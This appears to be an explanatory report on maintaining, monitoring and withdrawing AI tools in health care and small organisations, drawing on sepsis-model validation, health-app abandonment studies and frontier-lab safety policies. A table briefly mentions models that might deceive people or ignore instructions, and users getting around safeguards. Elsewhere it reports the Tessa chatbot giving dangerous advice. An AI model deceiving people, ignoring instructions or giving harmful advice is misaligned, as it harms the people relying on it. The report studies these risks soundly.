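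Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four large US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still gave many false alarms. At thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's setting.

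Upkeep matters more to what happened after a better version came out. In August 2025, nearly three years later, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Switching takes work, since all four health systems in the study first adjusted the new model to their own past patients. But Wong and colleagues don't report why the other organisations kept the original, and some may have stopped relying on its alerts.

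The effect of running the older version of the model on deaths is unknown, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Multiplying that figure by the hours of warning the old model failed to give would not produce a reliable estimate, because clinicians recognise many cases without an alert and may ignore alerts from a model that is usually wrong.

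### Missing patches and outdated answers

Failures can be easier to trace to skipped upkeep in a small firm than in a hospital. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs an AI model on its own server to keep its clients' data in the office. The software's developers publish a fix for a security flaw, but nobody at the firm installs it. Three months later, an intruder uses the flaw to copy the clients' tax records. Installing the fix would have prevented the break-in and might have taken an hour.

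The conclusion changes if the firm had connected the server to the internet without a password. That fault would date from installation, and a fully patched server would still have been open to anyone who found it. Either a competent installation or a periodic security check would have caught it. An investigator who finds both a missing password and a missing patch has to establish which one the intruder used before blaming the missing patch.

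A customer-facing chatbot can start giving wrong answers even if nobody changes it. If a shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but leaves the old policy in the chatbot's documents, the chatbot will offer refunds that the staff then refuse. The owner could catch this drift in five minutes by asking the chatbot a few common questions after each policy change. This invented example shows how to assign the cause of such a failure, but it isn't evidence of how often one happens.

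### Which cases support the claim?

The table judges each real case against the three conditions and gives the most plausible alternative to neglected upkeep.

| Case | Did it get worse in use? | Would upkeep have helped? | Known harm | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Yes, apparently after the vendor's upgrade | Probably, and cheaply | Dangerous advice to at least two testers | NEDA offered it to people outside its intended group |
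| UW Health's scribe | Yes, after the hospital's own change | It did | Risk to insurance claims | A badly designed template and weak training |
| Penn's cancer model | Yes, during the pandemic | More frequent checks might have | Hundreds of missed prompts, by Parikh's account | A sudden shock that few could have planned for |
| Veterans Affairs risk model | Its flags became less reliable | Only partly | A misleading quality statistic | Fewer patients went into hospital or died |
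| Epic's first sepsis model | Not shown | Yes, through local validation or by updating | Not measured | It was weak from the start |

Tessa is the strongest evidence that neglected upkeep causes harm, and the only case from outside a large health system. It is better evidence that a missing check led to dangerous output than that cost was the reason the check was missing. The hospital cases show that tools can fail after launch and that staff who check can find the failures. But these hospitals could afford to check, so their cases don't show what happens at a clinic without the money to do so.

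Published cases are also a poor sample of all failures, because incident-reporting networks can only record what somebody notices. Maxwell tried Tessa because its owner, NEDA, was closing a helpline and the closure was in the news. The AI Incident Database's entry for *Cass* links 46 reports to that incident. If NEDA had kept both the helpline and the chatbot, the same advice might have gone unreported for much longer. A food bank whose chatbot gives the wrong opening hours will probably never appear in such a database.

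Counting incidents can also overstate how often neglect causes harm, because an organisation that never checks its AI and has no trouble with it doesn't make the news. The count therefore leaves out both the failures that nobody saw and the neglected tools that worked well.

### Comparing monitored and unmonitored sites

None of these hospital studies compares patients at sites that monitor a tool with patients at sites that use it without monitoring. UW Health's trial randomised when clinicians started using the scribe, so it tests the scribe, not the monitoring. Such a comparison could exist in preprints, vendors' documents or institutions' own reports, which El Arab and colleagues' review did not systematically search.

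Researchers could adapt UW Health's design to answer the question. They could recruit small clinics that use the same scribe and randomly choose which ones receive monitoring first. Every clinic would get the same vendor updates, so a difference in results would be more likely to come from the monitoring. The researchers would also need to record what the monitoring cost and who did it to determine whether a clinic could afford it.

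A study of whether monitoring AI scribes makes clinics safer couldn't use the clinics' own error counts as its outcome. A clinic that monitors its scribe will find more errors than one that doesn't, and would look more dangerous for that reason alone. Independent reviewers would have to check signed notes from both groups without knowing which clinics had monitoring. If they found a dangerous error in an unmonitored clinic's notes, they would have to report it, which would make that clinic partly monitored. Reviewing the notes in batches would limit this problem but leave some patients at risk for longer.

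The study would also have to be large. Suppose that 1% of signed notes contain a dangerous error without monitoring and 0.5% do with it. To detect that difference with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the reviewers would need about 4,700 notes in each group if every note were independent. But notes from one clinic resemble each other, because the same few clinicians and templates produce them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

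1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of notes per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clinics. With 100 notes per clinic and a ρ of 0.01, the sample nearly doubles to 9,300 notes, or 93 clinics in each group. At ten minutes a note, the review would take about 3,100 hours. Detecting a difference in actual injuries, which are rarer than dangerous errors, would take many more clinics.

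Researchers could do a cheaper study using the sepsis model. Hospitals moved to the second version at different times, and many hadn't moved by August 2025. Researchers could compare the change in sepsis deaths at hospitals that switched with the change over the same months at hospitals that hadn't yet. This would test only the effect of installing an update, which is one part of upkeep. Hospitals that switched early may have more money and staff, and may have been improving their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so researchers would need to check that deaths in the two groups had followed similar trends before the switch.

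## What do studies of abandoned health apps show about AI tools?

Researchers have studied abandoned health apps and websites for more than twenty years, much longer than they have studied neglected AI tools. But writers use "abandonment" for three different events: users stop opening an app, a developer stops updating it, or an organisation withdraws it. Only studies of the last two bear directly on upkeep. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) examines the first, known as attrition, which can happen even to an app that its developer maintains perfectly.

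Most of these studies follow apps that people download for themselves. The few that follow organisations come from large hospitals, and none comes from a small firm or a charity.

### Users who stop

In *The Law of Attrition*, the best-known account of the subject, Eysenbach (2005) argued that a substantial share of users will leave any trial of an online health programme. He drew on other teams' trials, including one in which only 12 of 1,161 people finished a 12-week programme for panic disorder. Another programme, MoodGYM, is a five-module website for depression. Among people who found it on the open internet, 97 of 19,607 (0.5%) finished all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 (22.5%) in a trial.

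Eysenbach noticed that some of these losses formed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which means that roughly the same proportion of the remaining users left at each stage. If r is the share who go on to complete the next module, the share who complete k modules is

S(k) = rᵏ

For MoodGYM's five modules, r, the share of users who continued at each step, is about 0.35 on the open internet and 0.74 in the trial. The trial kept about twice the share of users at each step, so the share who finished was about 45 times as high. Eysenbach attributes the difference to "push" factors, such as research assistants contacting participants, though people who join a trial are probably more motivated to begin with.

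Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) later measured everyday use directly in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, using a year of data from a commercial panel on 93 Android apps with at least 10,000 installs each. For the median app, 3.9% of new users opened it on the 15th day and 3.3% on the 30th. For breathing-exercise apps, the median on the 30th day was zero. These figures count only people who opened the app on that day, so they leave out most people who use an app once a week. The developers of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, reported that 41.6% of users were still using it a month after installation.

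Trials produce much lower figures. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* (Meyerowitz-Katz, Ravi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 17 studies and found that 43% of participants dropped out (95% confidence interval 29% to 57%). The rate was 49% in observational studies and 40% in randomised trials, a difference that could be due to chance. Definitions of dropout varied so much between studies that the average means little. The trial with the lowest rate, 9%, counted anyone who sent a single report in a year as a user.

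The study closest to AI tools is *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 41 randomised trials of mental health chatbots. About 22% of people who received a chatbot dropped out, and more dropped out when no human supported it. But Jabir and colleagues counted people who didn't complete the final assessment. Eysenbach had warned that this differs from no longer using the programme, since a participant can fill in every questionnaire and never open the app. The trials also date from before mid-2022, and some of the chatbots followed fixed rules.

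These figures don't show that poor upkeep drove people away. Users of one asthma website liked it but stopped using it because it "did not fit into their everyday lives". But losing users makes upkeep harder to afford. If two of the five clinicians in the invented clinic go back to typing, the AI scribe produces 12,000 notes a year instead of 20,000. The manager's US$7,500 of fixed work then costs about 63 cents a note, up from 38.

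### Apps that vanish and apps that linger

*Quantifying App Store Dynamics* (Larsen, Nicholas and Christensen, 2016) examined how long developers keep apps about depression, bipolar disorder and suicide available. It used a script that searched the Australian Google and Apple stores for these apps every day from January to September 2015. When an app dropped out of the search results, the script searched for its unique identifier to check whether the app was gone or just less popular.

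Larsen and colleagues judged 347 of the depression apps clinically relevant. About a quarter of these disappeared in eight months, or one every 2.9 days on average. The second figure sounds alarming partly because they were tracking so many apps. On Android, 66% of the relevant apps were still available at the end, compared with 84% of the irrelevant ones that the same search found.

Other researchers have rechecked lists of apps after longer intervals. In *The Longevity of Mobile Apps for Cancer Recovery*, Färnqvist, Thiele and colleagues (2026) searched in December 2024 for 151 cancer apps that another team had catalogued in 2018. The table also includes counts from *Stress Management Apps*, *Smartphone Apps for Smoking Cessation* and *Availability of Spanish-Language Medical Apps in Google Play and the App Store*.

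| Kind of app | Number followed | Period | Gone by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 347 | January to September 2015 | About 25% |
| Smoking cessation | 228 | July 2021 to November 2022 | 31% |
| Stress management | 121 | Two years | 38% |
| Spanish-language medical apps | 26 | 2014 to 2019 | 46% |
| Cancer | 151 | 2018 to 2024 | 70% |

If the cancer apps disappeared from app stores at a steady rate, half were gone after about three and a half years. That figure isn't a reliable forecast for a clinic's AI scribe, because many of the apps were free and had no paying customers to object. An app can also leave a store because the store's operator removed it or the developer let an account lapse.

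For AI, the apps that stay in the store without upkeep matter more than those that vanish. Of the 45 cancer apps still available in 2024, 20 had received no update in 2023 or 2024. *mHealth Apps for Dementia Caregivers* reports a similar pattern among 35 apps, ten of which dated from 2012 to 2017. Only one of those ten still received regular updates. Developers had stopped updating six after an average of five years and had never updated the other three.

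An old update date doesn't prove that an app has become unsafe. A breathing timer may need no changes for years, while an app that recommends drug doses could become dangerous within months. Larsen and colleagues warned that people could be left with defunct apps on their phones that lack critical updates, but they didn't measure whether this hurt anyone. The date is even less informative for an AI product that runs on a vendor's server, because the vendor can replace the model without updating the app, or release cosmetic updates every month while leaving an outdated model in place.

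Developers' reasons for stopping are mostly unknown. Färnqvist and colleagues suspect the reasons were money and regulation, particularly the European Union's stricter rules for medical devices, which took effect in May 2021. But they compared a list from 2018 with one search in 2024, so they can't tell how many apps had disappeared before the rules changed.

*Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (Bell, Linardon and colleagues, 2026) identified 81 self-guided apps that researchers had tested in controlled trials, and could confirm that 42 were available to the public. The other 39 include apps whose status the team couldn't determine, so the study doesn't show that half of all tested apps have disappeared. The available apps had done no better in their trials than the others (average effects of 0.33 and 0.45 standard deviations, respectively, a difference that could be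 due to chance). This gives little support to the idea that apps disappear because they don't work, and suggests that evidence of benefit isn't enough by itself to secure money for an app's upkeep.

### When a company closes its product

Woebot Health launched Woebot, a mental health chatbot, on Facebook Messenger in 2017. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in late April 2025 that the company would retire the app on 30 June. Users had about two months to find an alternative and could download their conversations until the app closed. The company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July.

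Organisations had bought Woebot too. Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (October 2024) offered health plans a monthly subscription. The company reported that 43% of patients at one partner, Virtua Health, had activated the app, compared with an average of 18% for similar digital tools. A health plan that subscribed that month would have had the chatbot for about eight months, if its access ended when the app did. There seems to be no public account of what Virtua or the health plans offered patients afterwards, or whether their contracts gave them any protection.

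The 43% is a marketing figure, but it suggests that low use wasn't the whole problem. *Breaking News* (2025), a repost of a newsletter by the health news site STAT, reports that founder Alison Darcy shut the app down rather than keep struggling with the FDA's requirements. The agency had not explained how developers should test products built on large language models. The company survived, with nine people working on a new product that would avoid the FDA.

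By the founder's account, the cost of complying with the rules seems to have contributed to the app's abandonment. But that cost came largely from getting approval in the first place, rather than from checking a tool already in use. When the app closed, its users lost whatever benefit it had given them, but they weren't left with a tool whose advice kept getting worse.

A small clinic could lose its AI scribe in the same way. Wang and Wang cite an evaluation of AI scribes in England that described the vendor market as immature and volatile, and raised concerns about becoming locked in to one supplier. If the vendor closed, the clinic would notice because the drafts would stop arriving. If the clinic ran the software on its own computers, though, the scribe might keep working for years after the last security patch.

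### Why organisations withdraw tools

Researchers usually study withdrawals with the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published it in 2017 to explain why so many promising health technologies never become routine. They sorted the possible difficulties into seven areas and rated each as simple, complicated or complex. A programme that is complex in several areas is unlikely to last.

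NASSS was not designed for AI, but Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues applied it to a hospital AI tool in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) draws on 16 interviews and the minutes of 19 meetings to study the Southeast Asian hospital's information chatbot, which ran from December 2023 to February 2025. The study uses a different framework, but its findings fit the seven parts of NASSS.

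| Part of NASSS | What it asks | The hospital chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How predictable is the illness or need? | Staff wanted rosters, drug information and guidelines, which are simple to look up but keep changing. |
| Technology | Does the tool work with other systems? | It couldn't extract answers from PDF files, so it sent users the whole file. |
| Value | Is the tool worth having? | Many senior physicians could already find the information on their office computers. |
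| Adopters | Will people do what the tool requires of them? | Departments had to keep its content current and saw no obvious benefit from doing so. |
| Organisation | Does it have the money and capacity? | The hospital bought 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. |
| Wider system | Do regulators and outside bodies allow it? | An external IT agency had to approve every upload of hospital data. |
| Change over time | Can the tool adapt as its surroundings change? | New hospital systems took over some of its functions. |

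The chatbot worked well at first. In an emergency department pilot, it cut the time to find out who was on duty from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds. After the hospital-wide launch, the project team moved unused licences to junior doctors and nurses, who need information on their phones as they go around the wards. Activations and queries rose fourfold.

Upkeep then became harder. The IT agency announced its approval rule only after the launch and couldn't keep up with the requests, so new information reached the chatbot late or not at all. Around July 2024, the hospital replaced its roster system. The new roster app couldn't connect to the chatbot, and government rules prohibited the link anyway. Staff had looked up rosters more than any other content. The chatbot stayed in use for about seven more months without current rosters, and many users found that they couldn't use it to reach the right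 person.

People may keep relying on an unmaintained AI tool after its answers have become wrong, and this case comes closer to that danger than any of the app studies. The staff noticed the errors because a call to a doctor who isn't on duty fails immediately, and they switched to the new roster app. Yeow and colleagues don't report whether any patient waited longer for care as a result.

At the end of the first year, the hospital had to decide whether to double the number of licences. The project team weighed the low use against the cost of licences, secure hosting and user support, and recommended closing the chatbot. Failed upkeep caused some of the low use, since people had stopped using the chatbot when its rosters went out of date. But use would probably have been modest even with perfect rosters, because most staff had no licence and other systems did much the same job. Failed upkeep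 can therefore contribute to a withdrawal, but this case doesn't isolate its effect. Closing the chatbot also took work, as the hospital and the vendor kept meeting after the shutdown to review what had happened and settle the exit, with minutes running to September 2025.

American health systems give similar reasons for dropping tools. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) describes technology chiefs dropping AI that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. These are the executives' own accounts, and if nobody checked a tool, they may have noticed only that it was unpopular and missed other problems.

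Withdrawals of clinical AI are otherwise poorly documented. Wang and Wang looked for hospital tools that had been permanently withdrawn after entering operation, and found only the chatbot case. They also mention a large health system that had deployed ten AI tools and retired two, but they don't record what the retirements cost.

### After a chest X-ray tool was gone

A multi-site NHS trust in England withdrew an AI tool that triaged chest X-rays. It appears to be the tool studied earlier in *Evolution of radiology staff perspectives during artificial intelligence (AI) implementation* (Togher, Dean and colleagues, 2024). That tool flagged signs of possible lung cancer so that patients could have a CT scan the same day. *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the staff two months after the withdrawal and compared their answers with three surveys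 from before and during the tool's use.

The share of staff who agreed that the tool benefited patients hardly changed, from 71% before it arrived to 68% late in its use and 70% after its withdrawal. The share who reported a logistical burden fell from 52% soon after the tool started to 26% late in its use, then rose to 35% after the withdrawal. In written comments, some staff regretted the loss of clinical value and others were relieved. One source of strain had been talking to patients whom the AI had suddenly moved up the queue.

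Only 40 of 187 people replied (21.4%), so these percentages are rough. The rise from 26% to 35% could easily be due to chance, since 14 people reported a burden in each survey and only the number of respondents changed. Five of the 40 were staff who report on X-rays, the group that dealt most with the tool's results. Two of them were disappointed, and one said they had come to rely on it.

That last answer is a single comment, but it points to a risk that studies of consumer apps rarely consider. A radiologist who has relied on a tool for months may read films less well for a while after losing it. Packer and colleagues recommend assessing the effects before withdrawing a tool, phasing it out and supporting staff afterwards. A trust can follow that advice only if it has some warning, and they note that funding, contracts and strategy can change abruptly. Their staff survey did not measure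 whether losing the tool delayed any cancer diagnoses.

### Where the comparison with apps breaks down

Someone who stops using MoodGYM loses the help it might have given, but it can no longer misinform them. *Effects, Acceptability, and Use* reports that in a Dutch trial of an app to reduce drinking, 63% of participants dropped out in the first week and 96% had done so by the last. Heavier drinkers, who had the most to gain, were more likely to drop out, which is a serious failure for a public health programme.

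An AI tool at work is harder to abandon than a health app. Eysenbach limited his law of attrition to programmes that are neither mandatory nor critical to the participant's well-being, and much clinical software is mandatory, critical or both. A sepsis alert appears on a nurse's screen whether or not the nurse wants it. Wong and colleagues found that many organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model long after a better version came out. High attrition among app users is therefore no reason to expect staff to stop using a failing AI tool before it does harm.

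Low use does limit harm, other things being equal. Roughly,

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × damage per error

so a neglected tool that hardly anyone uses can't do much harm in total. Attrition reduces the number of uses, but it can also change who is left. Suppose each of the five clinicians signs 4,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and an unfixed fault doubles the rate of dangerous errors in the drafts from 1% to 2%. Three careful clinicians miss one such error in ten, and two hurried ones miss half. The clinic used to sign 52 dangerous errors a year and now signs 104. If two of the careful clinicians get fed up and go back to typing, use falls by 40% but the number of dangerous errors falls only to 88. If the two hurried clinicians leave instead, it falls to 24.

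These numbers are invented and ignore mistakes that clinicians make when they type. But careful clinicians may well be the first to stop using the scribe, because they see more of its errors. Attrition can protect patients only if ordinary users can recognise the failure. The hospital's staff could tell that a roster was out of date, but a clinician who signs a note with a missing diagnosis may never find out, and would then have no reason to stop using the scribe.

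A dosing app with old guidance can mislead people just as an AI tool can, and an AI product that its vendor switches off stops helping, as Woebot did. Either kind of tool is most dangerous when it keeps producing plausible answers after maintenance stops. App-store researchers have counted products in roughly that condition, such as the 20 cancer apps without a recent update, but they haven't tested whether the advice in them was still correct. Such a test would be fairly cheap, since a few clinicians could compare each app's advice with current guidelines, then do the same for AI tools whose vendors appear to have stopped updating them.

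Withdrawing a tool can also be the safe choice. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, a therapy chatbot he had launched the year before, because he decided it was too dangerous. Counting every abandoned product as a failure of upkeep would include Yara, even though closing it may have prevented harm. It would also include Tessa, the eating-disorders chatbot, even though its users were safer once the charity took it offline.

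How safely a tool can be withdrawn depends on what people can use instead, so an organisation needs to plan for withdrawal before it becomes necessary. The hospital's staff already had the new roster app, and the five-clinician clinic can go back to typing its notes, which is slow but familiar. Tessa's users were worse off because the charity was closing its helpline at the same time.

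## Do the safety practices of frontier AI laboratories work for small organisations?

Frontier laboratories have teams that plan for AI failures, so a clinic or charity might reasonably want to copy their methods. Some of the laboratories' work protects everyone who uses their models, and some has a cheap equivalent, but the rest depends on specialist staff. The evidence on adapting large institutions' practices to smaller organisations comes from US health care, so the charities and small firms in this section are invented examples.

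### What the laboratories do, and why

Some AI companies have policies that set out how they will test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Frontier laboratories' safety policies are mainly about catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly covers severe risks from the most powerful abilities of the company's models. These policies don't cover all of the laboratories' safety work, and OpenAI notes that its wider work also deals with many smaller harms. Laboratories report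 some of that work in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

| Laboratory practice | Main risk it addresses | What a small organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | A model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. | Inherit the benefit |
| Behaviour tests before release | A model might deceive people or ignore its instructions. | Inherit the benefit |
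| Refusal training and misuse filters | Users ask for dangerous help. | Inherit the benefit |
| Adversarial testing | Determined users get around the safeguards. | Inherit the benefit, but not repeat the work |
| Staged release | Some faults appear only in real use. | Copy it cheaply |
| Incident response | A released model causes or contributes to harm. | Copy parts of it cheaply |
| Continuous usage monitoring | People misuse the model after release. | Inherit some of the benefit, but not repeat the work |
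| Outside review | The laboratory judges its own model too kindly. | Inherit the benefit, but not repeat the work |

Laboratories differ in what they commit to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and how they will update their policies. Nine address how often they will test their models, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover capability elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out an ability before concluding that a model lacks it.

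Outside review also varies between laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for its risk reports and for outside reviews of them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

### What a small organisation inherits

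A small organisation inherits a safety practice when it benefits from it simply by using the model. Two such practices are refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, and misuse filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers, usually on the laboratory's servers. The laboratory can address these dangers once for all its customers because they are much the same everywhere. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous from a food bank's chatbot as from a hospital's.

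According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for any model that reaches its "High" level of biological or chemical capability before offering it externally. A clinic whose vendor uses such a model gets those safeguards without hiring anyone.

How much an organisation benefits from a developer's safety work depends on how it runs the model. If a bookkeeping firm downloads a model and runs it on its own server, it still gets the refusal training, which is part of the model, but loses any filters and usage monitoring that run on the developer's servers. A clinic that buys a finished product may not know which model or version it contains, and so can't look up what the developer tested.

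Misuse safeguards do little about ordinary mistakes. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, an AI scribe wrote the name of an antihistamine in place of a skin cream. Nothing in that sentence would have triggered a misuse filter, because the same sentence would be correct in another patient's note. A reviewer needs the recording of the consultation or the patient's record to recognise the mistake. The laboratory's monitoring staff may have neither, and they are looking for misuse.

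The laboratory also can't see the local workflow. UW Health's diagnosis codes became much less accurate after its staff left a list out of a note template, and no test of the underlying model would have revealed the problem. A model could also do well on a laboratory's general language tests but badly with the accents, drug names and background noise in a particular clinic.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives a more general reason for this. What a frontier model can do depends on its context, prompts, connected tools and the systems around it. The paper also notes that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models and assume a narrow system. An AI scribe is a narrow product built on a general model, so it falls between those standards and the guidance for frontier models. Someone other than the laboratory has to test the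 scribe, because the laboratory tests the general model.

Small local errors could add up to harm on the scale that worries the laboratories. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 clinics used the same AI scribe and its mistakes gravely injured one patient at each clinic every five years, 2,000 patients would be gravely injured each year. Each clinic would see what looked like a rare accident, and the laboratory's tests for weapons and cyberattacks would not detect the problem. A model that is safe in the laboratories' sense can therefore still be part of an unsafe service.

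### What it can copy cheaply

Small organisations can use low-cost versions of four practices: a staged rollout, an off switch, an incident log and a list of the AI tools in use. These require decisions and record-keeping more than technical skill, and they take less work when there are fewer users and tools.

A laboratory can release a model to a limited group before it opens access to everyone. The five-clinician clinic can do the same by having one clinician use the scribe for two weeks before the others start. That costs little except the delay, but it will reveal only common faults. If a fault affects a share p of notes, the chance that it appears at least once in n notes is

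1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One clinician writes about 160 notes in two weeks. A fault that affects one note in 50 has a 96% chance of appearing in that time, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 15% chance. The clinician also has to notice the fault. A staged rollout is therefore likely to catch a badly designed template but will probably miss a rare dosing error.

Turning off an AI system is simpler for a small organisation than for a laboratory, which may have to withdraw a model that millions of people rely on. A clinic can stop using its AI scribe and go back to typing notes. It should decide in advance who has the authority to do this, and check that the tool can be turned off. When a vendor adds an AI assistant to accounting software, for example, the customer may have no setting to disable it.

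An incident log can be a shared spreadsheet with the date, the tool, what went wrong and what someone did about it. It is useful because it combines what different people see. If a fault affects one note in 1,000, each of the five clinicians will meet it about four times a year and may dismiss it each time as an oddity. The log would show about 20 cases a year. Laboratories also have engineers who can find the cause of an incident and change the model. The log can't replace them, but it gives the clinic specific cases to send to its vendor.

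A small organisation can list the AI tools it uses in perhaps an afternoon. A laboratory knows which models it has released, but a charity may have AI in its email, donor database and translation service that nobody chose. Until somebody lists these tools, nobody can recheck them after an update or turn them off in an emergency.

### What does not shrink

Specialist test teams are hard to scale down because their main cost is expertise. An adversarial tester has to know how attackers trick models and how the product handles its data, however few people use it. A legal-aid charity could hire a tester for a few days, but the next update might make the results out of date, and the charity would then have to pay for another test.

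Continuous review has a similar problem, since someone has to be available even when nothing is happening. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. A charity that wanted this for an advice chatbot might need more reviewers than it has other staff. It could manage with fewer by turning the chatbot off outside office hours, but then people who need advice at night would go without.

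Hospitals have the same difficulty in a milder form. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make three people jointly responsible for each AI model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. It also notes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. The five-clinician clinic could make one of its clinicians the clinical lead, but it has no one who could serve as the data scientist.

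Better monitoring methods may help large organisations more than small ones. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2026) proposes monitoring each of a language model's abilities, such as summarising, across many uses rather than monitoring every task separately. This could save a lot of repeated work for a hospital with 30 tools that summarise text, but it would save almost none for a clinic with one AI scribe, which has only one task to monitor. The paper also warns that the infrastructure would be expensive for institutions that don't already have strong data systems.

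An organisation can buy outside review without employing the reviewer, but a reviewer new to a clinic has to learn about its patients and templates, which takes about as long for five clinicians as for fifty. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) argue in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that much of this work should happen once, centrally. They point out that hospitals don't test every doctor's competence from scratch because they can rely on state licensing agencies, and that no such agency exists for AI. A hospital would still have to monitor how a centrally approved tool performs on its own wards, as it does with licensed doctors.

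### Stanford's framework

Health care has gone further than most fields in turning these ideas into instructions for deployers. One of the clearest examples is the framework that Stanford Health Care, a large academic health system, uses to monitor its own AI. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) organises this framework around three principles.

System integrity means that the tool is running properly. Staff check for downtime, software errors and side effects from changes to other IT systems. Performance means that the tool stays accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change. Impact means that clinicians or patients still benefit from it. A scribe that drafted a note for every consultation but had begun to leave out diagnoses would pass on integrity and fail on performance. If its notes were accurate but the clinicians had gone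 back to typing their own, it would fail only on impact.

A Stanford monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who has to act if it changes and what they should do. The last three are the most useful to a small organisation. For the small clinic's scribe, the plan might have the practice manager count medication errors each month in 50 drafts that a clinician has checked against the recordings. If there were more than three errors, the manager would report them to the vendor and ask the clinicians to check every drug name until a retest was clean. The threshold is invented, and 50 drafts are too few to detect a small change, but the clinic would have decided in advance what counts as a bad result and how to respond.

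This emphasis on action is unusual. Wang and Wang cite a systematic review of 25 frameworks for clinical AI, which found that the frameworks covered planning more often than later action. An organisation that follows such a framework could approve a tool carefully and still not know what to do when it fails.

Naming a responsible person costs almost nothing, and a small clinic may find it easier than Stanford does. Keyes and colleagues describe how hard it is to fit monitoring into complex organisations where people have conflicting priorities and define success differently. Five clinicians can resolve those differences in a short meeting. Measurement is harder for a small clinic. Keyes and colleagues list the effort and cost for health systems with limited resources among the framework's challenges, and they offer it as a template and starting point, not as something every health system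 could adopt whole. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours, about three-quarters of the time that the clinic's manager has in a year for all upkeep.

A named person also needs time to do the job. Wang and Wang warn that a hospital that treats monitoring as general IT overhead can overlook whether its existing staff can absorb the extra work without cutting other services. If the clinic adds monitoring the scribe to the manager's duties without freeing up time for it, the planned monitoring may not happen.

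Stanford isn't typical of large institutions either. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, found that most of the institutions or research groups it covered used ad hoc methods. One senior informatics doctor at a major academic medical center recalled that about five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything". The center then started checking its tools once a year, on the reasoning that something was better than nothing. A small clinic that checks its AI scribe every month may already do so more often than some major hospitals have.

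### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, has tried to write guidance that suits both kinds of organisation. It worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and technology companies. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (September 2025), has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

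The guidance was fairly flexible from the start. It lets an organisation oversee AI through an existing team, led by someone with technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available". Vendors or other outside parties can help with monitoring, and the organisation should log AI problems in its existing system for patient safety events where it can.

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise organisations to validate tools regularly, build an AI dashboard, check for bias and keep the governing board informed. Palmieri and colleagues, who are legal scholars, expect this to require substantial new investment, and consider continuous monitoring perhaps one of the most demanding parts. They doubt that a small community hospital could carry out an independent bias audit, and conclude that the guidance "may be aspirational" for many hospitals. This is an informed judgement about what hospitals can afford,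 as they give no cost estimate.

Organisations can reduce the work by matching it to the risk. The guidance recommends asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while those that only help with administration or documentation need periodic ones.

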